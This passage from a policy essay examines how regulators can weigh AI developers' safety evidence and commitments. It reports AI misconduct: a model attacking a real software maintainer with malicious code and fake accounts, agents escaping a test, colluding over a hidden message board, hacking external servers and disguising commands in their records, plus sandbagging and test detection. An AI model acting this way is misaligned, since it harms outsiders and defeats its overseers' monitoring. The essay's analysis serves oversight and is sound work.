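A regulator can also give weight to what the developer meant when it wrote the commitment, if a record from before the dispute shows it. This would protect a developer that made an honest drafting mistake. But courts interpreting contracts are wary of intentions that one side kept to itself, because the other side relied on the words. A regulator has the same reason for caution, since the public and the developer's own employees had only the published text.

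A regulator could also defer to the developer's interpretation of its own commitment. American courts sometimes defer in this way when a government agency interprets its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court limited this deference to cases where the rule is genuinely ambiguous after careful study, the agency's reading is reasonable, and that reading reflects the agency's considered judgment. A convenient position that an agency adopts for a lawsuit does not qualify. OpenAI's reading might be reasonable, but its timing would count against it. Deference is also harder to justify for a developer, which profits from its own interpretation and lacks an agency's public mandate.

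These methods give a developer different reasons to write clearly. Suppose a promise that looks strict earns it $6 million worth of trust. There is an even chance that a future model will trigger the promise, and keeping it would then cost $20 million, or $10 million on average. A clear, strict promise therefore loses the developer $4 million, and a clear, narrow one earns and costs nothing. Ambiguous wording can earn the trust without the cost:

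| How the regulator resolves the ambiguity | Value of ambiguous wording to the developer |
| --- | --- |
| Defers to the developer | +$6 million |
| Follows a private record of the narrow meaning | +$6 million |
| Follows a published record of the narrow meaning | $0 |
| Reads the text against the developer | −$4 million |

If the regulator defers, the developer does best by being ambiguous. Privately recording what it intended doesn't change this, because readers still assume the promise is strict. Publishing that record removes the advantage, since nobody gives the developer credit for a promise it has said it did not make. If the regulator is not certain to defer, ambiguity stops helping the developer when the strict reading would prevail more than 60% of the time.

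The best rule might therefore be to read an ambiguous clause against the developer unless the developer had published its intended meaning, or filed it with the regulator, before knowing which models the clause would affect. But developers would then promise less. They could also replace ambiguous clauses with vague ones, which have no strict reading for a regulator to enforce. "Appropriate safety mitigations" can mean almost anything, so a regulator that read it against OpenAI would still not know which safeguard was missing.

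### Reasons for a change and lists of changes

OpenAI promised to fix the ambiguity in a later version of its framework. When a developer revises a framework, readers need to know which commitments have changed. Zhu's September 2026 study of revised frameworks showed how much an official could miss by relying on developers' explanations. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks, though only seven of the twelve had published more than one labelled version. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded which had changed in substance.

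The earlier figures for unidentified changes come from the eight pairs that came with an account from the developer. The figure was 64% under a strict standard, which required the account to reveal the particular change and its direction, and 30% under a lenient one, which required only a general mention. About a third of the changes met only the lenient standard. For example, a developer might say that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive without saying which ones.

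Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Under the strict standard, developers' accounts omitted 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

The newer framework in one of the pairs is the one disputed in February. When OpenAI replaced its original Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened 2 and added 10. Its list of twelve changes did not identify 57% of these under the strict standard. The earlier version had committed OpenAI to keep enabling external research and government access. The new one left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and the list did not mention this.

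The 75% share of weakenings leaves out the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. Treating them all as strengthenings would lower the share to 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became safer, because a new commitment is not always worth as much as one that a developer dropped. Zhu also coded commitments that were partly strengthened and partly weakened as weakened, but leaving these out lowers the 75% only to 70%.

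Language models did most of the initial coding and all of the reliability checks. Their codes agreed well on whether a commitment had changed and how, but less well on whether an announcement was full or partial, the distinction that accounts for the difference between the 64% and 30% figures. All the coders were Claude models made by Anthropic, whose framework was in the study. Two other Claude models coded a sample and produced strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample, so the finding does not depend on one model. However, the models might still share a bias, and they all used Zhu's rules.

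Zhu argues from these results that SB 53 requires the wrong document from developers. The required justification explains why a developer made a revision, but only a list shows what changed. Longer accounts did not clearly help. Developers that itemised more changes tended to leave fewer unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. A redline marks every difference between two texts, but readers have to work out which edits matter.

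The February dispute shows a weakness in relying on a developer's list of material changes. Suppose OpenAI adds long-range autonomy to the safeguards column. The Midas Project would call this a weakening. OpenAI would call it a clarification of what the text had always meant, and could leave it off the list in good faith. A redline would show the new words either way. A regulator should therefore ask for both a list and a redline, and require the list to include any edit that would change the outcome on some reasonable reading of the old text.

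Regulators should also keep their own copies. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic has published a list of changes to its framework for SB 53 but has withdrawn three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

### Learning or lowering the bar

Developers can reply that a weaker commitment isn't necessarily a worse one. The first frameworks were guesses about models that did not yet exist. A threshold may turn out to catch harmless models, or a required test may stop distinguishing strong models from weak ones. A developer that never lowered a standard would waste effort it could spend on real dangers. Early caution could also explain why most changes to existing commitments weakened them.

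Biased judgment could produce the same record. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have forced the company to slow down while its rivals kept going. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. But people under that pressure may sincerely find the reassuring evidence more convincing, and they will then explain their judgment by citing what they learned.

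Timing only slightly helps outsiders judge whether a company's reading of its own commitment is biased. OpenAI noticed the ambiguity in its framework when a model first triggered the clause, which looks convenient. But that is also when its staff would first have had to apply the clause closely, so an unbiased company might have noticed the ambiguity then too.

An example from xAI is harder to excuse. By Gallagher's account, its August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. xAI may have learned that the test was irrelevant to coding models, but it apparently had only a week after publishing the limit to do so.

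Most cases are less clear because the evidence behind the change is private. Outsiders see the new standard and the developer's explanation, but not the test results the developer relied on or the results that would have led it to make the standard stricter. They also rarely learn whether the next release would have passed the old standard, but a regulator can ask. If every pending model would have passed, commercial pressure is a less likely explanation for lowering the standard.

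A developer can make its case easier to believe by stating in advance when it would lower a standard. OpenAI's framework does this for one situation, allowing the company to relax safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must also find that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Developers could write similar conditions for lowering a standard in response to new evidence, including what the evidence would have to show and who outside the company would review it.

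## Obtaining evidence that separates the interpretations

A developer's explanations, conduct and published commitments can be consistent with several interpretations of its safety evidence. The regulator then needs new evidence that would differ depending on which interpretation is true.

In the invented case, the clean report left the regulator 77% confident that the model lacks the ability to guide someone through making a biological weapon. It put the chance of weak testing at 14% and the chance of underperformance at 9%. Suppose it orders one more round of tests and the model fails again. The figures below are made up:

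| Further test | Chance of failing if the model lacks the ability | If the first tests were too weak | If the model underperformed | Belief afterwards that it lacks the ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same tests again | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 78% |
| The same tests on a version that does not refuse | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 85% |
| Two months' work by skilled outside testers on that version | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 94% |

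Repeating the tests provides almost no new evidence. Removing the refusals mostly addresses underperformance, but weak testing could still explain the results. Only the most expensive option addresses both, and even then a model that deliberately holds back might continue to. Before any test, the regulator should have the developer state what each result would mean.

### Replaying the July incident

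The UK's AI Security Institute has run a test of this kind on a model's behaviour. In July 2026 it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on an exercise that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

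Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". Perhaps it attacked them only because it took them for characters in the exercise. Or perhaps it would have used any route to the data, and calling them personas merely justified the one it had found. Clearer information about what is real should stop the attacks if the first explanation is right, but shouldn't make much difference if the second is.

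*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how the institute tried to find out. On long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 resumed the task from the edited summary, while another AI system simulated the responses to its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of editing, from no edits to 16.

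The edits did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials, counting preparation as well as attempts. This counts against the explanation that it acted only because it thought the setting was simulated. The researchers then added a section telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 trials. They were rightly concerned by those three, but the drop from 25 also shows that an explicit prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than facts about who would get hurt.

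The replay can't be decisive, however many trials the institute runs. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Mythos 5 saw through the replay and treated everything in it, including the edits, as fiction. It would then have kept attacking even if the innocent explanation of the original incident were true:

> Chance of no fall in attacks if the innocent explanation is true: about 0.2
>
> Chance of no fall if it is false: about 1
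>
> Likelihood ratio against the innocent explanation: 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5

Another thousand trials would leave the ratio at 5. To raise it, the researchers would need better evidence that the model believed the edits. They got some by stopping the task and asking Mythos 5 about its situation. After about four edits, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models compared often did the same, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in just three. Asking a model what it would do is therefore not a reliable substitute for a regulator watching it work.

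Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because training had favoured finishing tasks. They listed 15 types of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It presumably could have reasoned better, since it was more capable than some of the models that made fewer such errors. The fact that all 15 types support the same conclusion is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers knew that the maintainer was real and might have been slower to notice bad arguments for that. They also had no access to information about training, so their explanation of the cause is a hypothesis.

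The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that a fall in detected faults may mean fewer faults or less visible ones, and that an independent monitor can help tell which.

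A replay like this one shows how a model behaves when circumstances change, which even its developer may not know. It also needs the developer's help. The institute worked closely with Anthropic throughout, had the models' full reasoning, and ran them without cyber safeguards. The institute was investigating an accident in its own laboratory, which gave it some reason to focus on the model's conduct instead of the open internet connection. It has since tightened its security and shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

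### Reviewers with inside access

Testing a model does not reveal how many other tests the developer ran or whether its staff doubted the conclusion. An outside reviewer given access to the company's internal information can find out. METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports this way in 2025. In one of these reports, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public.

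The later reviews show how criticism before publication can improve a developer's case. METR reviewed the February and March 2026 versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the March one (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would help in places. A regulator should ask for the first draft as well as the final version, because the final version shows how good a case the developer can make with help but not what it would have been content to publish without it.

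METR was less satisfied with another Anthropic report, which argued that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) published its original review in May together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. In the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers wrote that they did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Unlike the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case, they had read non-public material. The risk could still be low even if the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. The review also makes METR's favourable findings more believable, because it shows that METR doesn't approve every report.

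Anthropic still largely decides when an outside review takes place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not. A regulator can't infer much from one missing review. But if developers commissioned reviews only for reports they felt sure of, the published reviews would be more favorable than a representative sample.

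### What the investigators found at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

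A regulator can compare METR's explanation with the one in OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": the test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online.

The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found a different main motive. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as solutions. They held back from using them because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code they had obtained improperly. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If the agents only wanted answers, OpenAI could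 remove much of the temptation by hiding the answers better. But that would not stop agents that already have the answers from looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

Both OpenAI and the outside investigators report that agents tried to tamper with their records. OpenAI says the tampering it found never reached the records it uses for grading and monitoring. The investigators found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, in what appeared to be small trials of the technique. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators, so a regulator should ask for both records and compare them.

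OpenAI's word "rare" is harder to accept, largely because of facts OpenAI itself published. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had begun leaving one another notes during training in May. In late June, agents in the same kind of test took over the server they were using to pass notes. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about the activity and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were out of bounds. Conditions that are each common may still rarely occur together, but a similar combination had occurred only weeks earlier.

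METR could not settle that question because the terms agreed with OpenAI excluded it. The investigators were to cover what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why. They were not to assess whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. They could therefore test competing explanations of why the agents acted as they did, but not competing views of how likely it was to happen again.

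Within those limits, the investigators handled the risk of selective disclosure well. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that the set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. To check the larger set, they took 100 random messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcript that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A regulator could check the invented developer's test results the same way, by picking random entries from the computer logs and asking for the report that matches each one.

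Reliance on AI agents also weakened the investigation. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They found that it made errors and adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They also could not run the other model, which had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, but at OpenAI they could only do the interviews.

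### Access, independence and publication

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers will face this pressure whenever a developer can decline to invite them back.

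OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotes of the agents' reasoning to thirty and cut some context about how the main model was trained. In return, METR could publish a statement about whether the redactions had hidden anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Such a statement takes little effort and is useful because a developer that cut an inconvenient finding would have to persuade the reviewer to vouch for the cut or accept a public note that it had happened.

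*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the September 2026 proposal, would replace one-off invitations with a standing arrangement. It builds partly on a pilot in March, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. Under the proposal:

- Reviewers would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request.
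- They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months.
- The reviewers would say whether any of the developer's redactions affected their conclusions.
- Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if that failed.

OpenAI's November programme falls short of this because its assessors can't read internal messages. Anthropic has agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR, which can be extended and is already much longer than six days.

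Under the proposal, the developer still hosts the reviewers and must agree to admit them. Illinois's new law also lets large developers choose who conducts the yearly third-party audit it requires. A regulator could make reviewers less dependent on the developer by choosing them itself, or by guaranteeing their access for several years so that one harsh report couldn't end it. The regulator should also receive the unredacted report directly. Even with these measures, reviewers will mostly find facts that were recorded, such as an unreported thirteenth test in the logs, and will rarely learn of doubts that nobody wrote down.

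### Pricing out unsafe applicants

Inside reviews take months of skilled work for each developer. A regulator might instead set terms that only a compliant developer would accept, so that a developer's decision to apply shows whether it is compliant. In the signalling models of delay, the delay happened to be a greater burden for careless developers, whereas here the regulator would design the terms to have that effect.

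Work by Bates and others on hypothesis tests for self-interested applicants shows why the usual standards of proof may not be enough. Suppose it costs $10 million to enter an approval process, and approval is worth $1 billion in revenue. The regulator uses a test that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe systems, a rate that many scientists would find acceptable. An applicant that knows its system is unsafe can work out what it stands to gain:

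> Average revenue from applying: 0.05 × $1 billion = $50 million
>
> Average profit after the entry cost: $50 million − $10 million = $40 million

Applying is a good bet, so unsafe developers will apply in large numbers. If 100 of them do so alongside 20 safe developers, and the test approves 80% of safe systems, the regulator will approve five unsafe systems and 16 safe ones. Nearly a quarter of the approved systems will be unsafe, even though the test is wrong about only one unsafe system in twenty. To remove the profit, the false-approval rate must be no higher than the entry cost divided by the revenue:

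> $10 million ÷ $1 billion = 1%

A safe developer with an 80% chance of approval would still apply. The regulator could also keep the 5% test and raise the entry cost to $50 million, but that might exclude a small, careful company that expects to earn only $40 million. The limit also depends on revenue, which the applicant knows better than the regulator. Deterring an unsafe developer that expects to earn $5 billion would require a false-approval rate of 0.2% or less. Charging a percentage of later revenue wouldn't help, because an applicant that fails has no revenue to charge.

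### When such terms exist

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator could set terms that attract every compliant developer and deter all the others. In their model, the regulator sees only a sample of a system's behaviour, such as a set of test results. Only the developer knows the system's evidence distribution, which gives the probability of each result the regulator might see. A rule divides the possible distributions into compliant and non-compliant ones.

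The regulator charges an entry fee C and offers a menu of licences. Each licence says how much the developer may earn after each possible result, from nothing up to a maximum R, which is larger than C. The menu works if it meets two conditions:

> For every non-compliant developer, average earnings under every licence ≤ C
>
> For every compliant developer, average earnings under at least one licence > C

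They prove that a menu meeting both conditions exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. "Convex" means that if two distributions are non-compliant, so is every random mixture of them. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, so a system exactly on the boundary counts as non-compliant.

Convexity is necessary because averages mix in a simple way. Suppose a developer sends a share s of its users to system A and the rest to system B. Under any licence:

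> Average earnings from the mixture = s × (earnings from A) + (1 − s) × (earnings from B)

If A and B are both non-compliant, a working menu gives each of them at most C, so a mixture of the two can't earn more than C either. If a rule counted that mixture as compliant, no licence on a working menu could attract that developer.

Closure and convexity are also sufficient. A flat boundary can separate a closed, convex set from any point outside it. Here, the boundary corresponds to a score for each test result, chosen so that the compliant developer's average score is above zero and every non-compliant developer's is zero or below. The regulator then offers a licence that pays C plus a small multiple of the score. The compliant developer earns more than C on average, and no non-compliant one does. The theorem therefore guarantees the compliant developer a profit, but it may be too small to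 be attractive.

### Why a checklist can fail

Regulators like checklists, and a checklist can easily break the convexity condition. Suppose a system must answer fewer than 10% of dangerous requests in biology and fewer than 10% in cybersecurity. A developer has two models that both fail:

| System | Dangerous biology requests answered | Dangerous cyber requests answered | Meets both limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
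| Model A | 2% | 14% | No |
| Model B | 14% | 2% | No |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 8% | 8% | Yes |

The developer can comply without improving either model. Any terms that deter A and B would also turn away an honest developer whose single model answers 8% of both kinds of request, because that developer produces the same evidence. Each limit would be enforceable by itself, but the two together are not, because a system is non-compliant if it fails either one, and the union of two convex sets is usually not convex.

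Singh and colleagues suggest that a cautious regulator could treat every mixture of non-compliant systems as non-compliant. In this example, a system would comply only if its two percentages added to less than 10. A model that answered 4% of each kind of request would comply, but the one that answered 8% of each would not. Half of the combinations that met the original checklist would fail the new rule. The regulator could instead license biology and cybersecurity uses separately, if developers could confine a model to one of them.

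Whether the random mixture evades the limits depends on their purpose. If harm depends on the share of dangerous requests that get an answer, the mixture is as safe as the honest model, and a regulator may not mind allowing it. If the regulator objects to any model that answers 14% of dangerous requests, perhaps because someone might steal that model and use it alone, it is collecting the wrong evidence and needs separate results for each model, which requires knowing which model gave each answer.

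The same problem affects rules about the worst-served group of users, because a mixture of two models that fail different groups can look acceptable. Singh and colleagues tested their approach on rules about fairness and about models that rely on spurious features (misleading shortcuts in the data), using both artificial and real datasets. They built their terms from collections of ordinary hypothesis tests and report that the experiments support the theory. Those are sensible places to start, but prediction errors are common and mostly measurable, whereas a regulator worried about biological weapons hopes never to observe the outcome it is trying to prevent.

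### Whether a fee can stand in for harm

These terms deter only developers that know they are non-compliant. A careless developer may believe that its model is safe. If it thinks it has a 90% chance of approval when the true figure is 1%, it will pay $10 million to apply. It will still fail the test 99 times in 100, but the fee will not have deterred it. In the invented case, the developer may not know whether it is compliant because it has not looked hard enough for the dangerous ability.

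Developers also want things other than revenue. One that expects to win a race by releasing first, or that wants the prestige, may accept a loss on the application. Singh and colleagues state that their terms work through incentives and do not physically prevent deployment. A developer could also skip the application and use the model inside its own company, where a market licence does not apply.

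A developer might also obtain the regulator's test, or something close to it, and adjust its model until it passes before paying the fee. Its chance of approval could then be near 100% even if the model were still unsafe. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep the test secret and replace it often, and it would still face models that can detect when they are being tested.

The most serious difficulty is that the fee balances the developer's revenue and takes no account of the damage to everyone else. Suppose an unsafe model, once approved, has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and an overconfident developer applies despite the fee:

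> Expected harm = 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The expected harm is a hundred times the $10 million fee. The regulator can't raise the fee to match, because approval is worth only $1 billion and no developer, safe or unsafe, would then apply. Fining the developer afterwards has a similar limit, since a company can't pay more than it owns. The alternative is a better test. The false-approval rate would have to be 0.01% to bring the expected harm down to $10 million, which is a hundredth of the rate that removes the profit. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a rate would take about 30,000 trials with no approvals, each on an independent model known to be unsafe, and nobody has that many such models.

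A fee or deposit is more useful when a breach would otherwise cost the developer less than it stands to earn, and when the regulator can detect the breach. The hypothetical developer could deposit $50 million and lose it if an inspector found a test missing from its list. This would carry little risk for a developer with a complete list, but one that had left out a thirteenth test would have to weigh the chance that the inspector would find it in the logs.

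## Deciding when several interpretations remain

A regulator may have to decide before it knows which interpretation is right. In the invented case, the model has the dangerous ability under two of the interpretations, weak testing and underperformance. Release is equally dangerous under both, so the regulator can treat both as "unsafe" when it decides.

Suppose the regulator can allow full release, allow staged release to a few hundred vetted laboratories with a review after some months, or refuse. It scores the losses in arbitrary units:

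| Decision | Loss if the model is safe | Loss if it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Staged release | 10 | 30 |
| Refusal | 25 | 5 |

Refusing a safe model means a loss of 25 in benefits. Refusing an unsafe one still means a loss of 5, because most of its users would have done useful things with it. Staged release delays most of the benefits and lets some harm through before the regulator can stop it. If the regulator could accept any loss up to 30, staged release would be acceptable under every interpretation, and the regulator would not have to settle which one is true. A regulator that wants the best option, not just an acceptable one, needs a rule for choosing.

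### Three rules

The usual rule is to choose the option with the least expected loss. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe:

> Release: 100p
>
> Staged release: 10 + 20p
>
> Refusal: 25 − 20p

Release is best if p is below 12.5%, staged release if p is between 12.5% and 37.5%, and refusal if p is above 37.5%. The regulator's central estimate was 23%, which favours staged release. But p ranged from 7% to 41% depending on the prior, so officials with different priors could read the same submission and correctly choose anything from release to refusal.

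The economist Charles Manski has long studied decisions like this, where the evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single one. In *Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2013), he discusses two rules that need only the range. The first is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The second is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would at the same probability.

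| Decision | Expected loss at 7% | Expected loss at 41% | Worst case | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 7 | 41 | 41 | 24 |
| Staged release | 11 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| Refusal | 24 | 17 | 24 | 17 |

Staged release does about 4 worse than release, the best choice at 7%, and about 1 worse than refusal, the best choice at 41%. Its maximum regret is therefore about 4, and it ranks first under both rules.

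The evidence still matters under these rules because it limits the range of p. If p could be anything from 0 to 100%, refusal would have the smallest worst-case loss, at 25, and would tie with staged release on regret. The weak evidence in the submission is enough to move a cautious regulator from refusal to staged release.

### When the losses change

These results depend on the loss table, which is as hard to defend as the probabilities. Small changes to it can reverse the decision:

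| Change to the table | Least expected loss, from 7% to 41% | Least worst case | Least maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe release costs 40, not 100 | Release throughout | Release | Release |
| Unsafe staged release costs 60, not 30 | Release up to 20%, refusal from about 21% | Refusal | Staged release |
| Unsafe staged release costs 80 | Release up to 21%, refusal above | Refusal | Refusal |
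| Unsafe release costs 1,000 and unsafe staged release 300 | Refusal throughout | Refusal | Refusal |

In the top and bottom rows, officials who disagree about the probability would still make the same decision. If the possible harm is large enough, a regulator can spend less time arguing about whether its probability is 7% or 41%.

The second row shows that removing an option the regulator would not choose can change the regret rule's result. Staged release wins there with a maximum regret of 14, against 17 for refusal. If a new law rules out full release, the regulator no longer compares refusal with it, so refusal's maximum regret falls to 10 and refusal wins. The worst-case rule avoids this problem but uses only the most pessimistic figure for each option. Manski does not claim that any one rule is correct. A regulator can at least commit to a rule before it sees the submission, so that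 nobody can pick the rule that gives the answer they want.

### Testing before deciding

The invented regulator could also order the two months of outside testing on a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A model without the ability would fail those tests 95% of the time, and a capable one 20% of the time. Starting from a 23% chance that the model is unsafe:

> Fails again (78% of the time): 6% chance that it is unsafe, so release, with an expected loss of 5.9
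>
> Succeeds at least once (22%): 83% chance that it is unsafe, so refuse, with an expected loss of 8.5
>
> Average: 0.78 × 5.9 + 0.22 × 8.5 ≈ 6.5

Staged release now would have an expected loss of 14.6, and running the tests first would reduce that by about 8. For officials who started at 7% and 41%, the reductions would be about 4 and 6, respectively. If the loss of 25 for refusing a safe model represents a year of lost benefits, a two-month delay adds about 4. The official who started at 7% would then roughly break even, and the others should want the tests. The regulator should therefore order the tests, release the model if it fails again, and refuse release if it succeeds.

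That conclusion depends on the tests reliably identifying capable models. If a capable model would fail them half the time, perhaps because it was deliberately holding back, the tests would save only about 2 from the central estimate, and staged release would be the better choice.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. How heavy it should be follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose staged release isn't available. Releasing an unsafe model costs 95 more than refusing it, and refusing a safe one costs 25 more than releasing it:

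> Highest acceptable chance that the model is unsafe = 25 ÷ (25 + 95) = 21%

The developer would have to persuade the regulator that its model is at least 79% likely to be safe. The clean report raised that probability to 77%, so the developer narrowly fails. If both errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, much like the standard in most civil courts. If an unsafe release carried a loss of 1,000, the threshold would be about 97.5%.

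A separate reason to make the developer produce the evidence is that it can do so most cheaply. If the regulator had to prove danger, a developer could improve its chances by testing less. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, applies a similar principle to liability. It objects that AI developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and argues that responsibility for preventing harm should sit with those best able to prevent it.

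A strict burden delays useful systems, and the people who would have benefited from them rarely know what they missed. Officials get blamed for an accident but not for a medicine that arrives a year late, so they may act as if refusing a safe model did no harm. If the table lists that loss as zero, refusal is always the best choice. If a model could speed up medical research so much that the loss from refusing it would be 100, the highest acceptable chance of danger would rise from 21% to 51%.

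Strict rules can also favour large firms. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $20 million safety case that would bankrupt a start-up. In 2024, a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. SCL, a society for technology law, reported that the committee feared a few firms could rapidly consolidate their control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing before the release of the most advanced models. Microsoft may be sincerely worried, or it may expect to cope with the tests better than smaller rivals.

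The best reply is to make the burden depend on the danger. Microsoft itself proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk, and most start-ups do not train models at the frontier. A government could also pay for the tests and set itself a deadline for reading the results. In a June debate in the Lords reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker called the choice between regulation and innovation a recurring "falsehood" and argued for regulation of the right size. That principle does not settle what the right size is. The formula at least makes the disagreement specific, because a critic who thinks the burden is too heavy has to argue that the harm is smaller or the lost benefits larger.

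### Limited testing, then a second decision

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that can decide twice. In the first period, the regulator permits either full release or beta testing, which limits the developer to a certain number of users. Beta testing may produce public information about the harm. In the second period, the regulator uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

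The developer in the model is more optimistic than the regulator and bears only a small part of the harm its system causes to other people. Economists would usually correct this with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. If the developer and the regulator agreed about the risks, a tax equal to the actual damage would work. Suppose instead that release would earn $100 million and that the regulator sees a 10% chance of $2 billion in harm, while the developer sees a 2% chance. The regulator expects $200 million in harm and wants no release. The developer expects to pay only $40 million in tax, so it goes ahead. Limited liability makes this worse, because a developer that can't pay more than the $100 million it earned would expect to pay only $10 million even if it accepted the 10% figure.

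The regulator could tax the developer in advance for the harm it expects the system to cause. In the second period, a crude tax works because the regulator can take all the revenue from a harmful system and none from a beneficial one. The first period is harder because the tax must also lead to a trial of the right size. The right tax depends on the developer's beliefs about the risks, and more optimistic developers should pay more. Guerreiro and his co-authors point out that if the regulator simply asked developers what they believed, they would pretend to be pessimistic.

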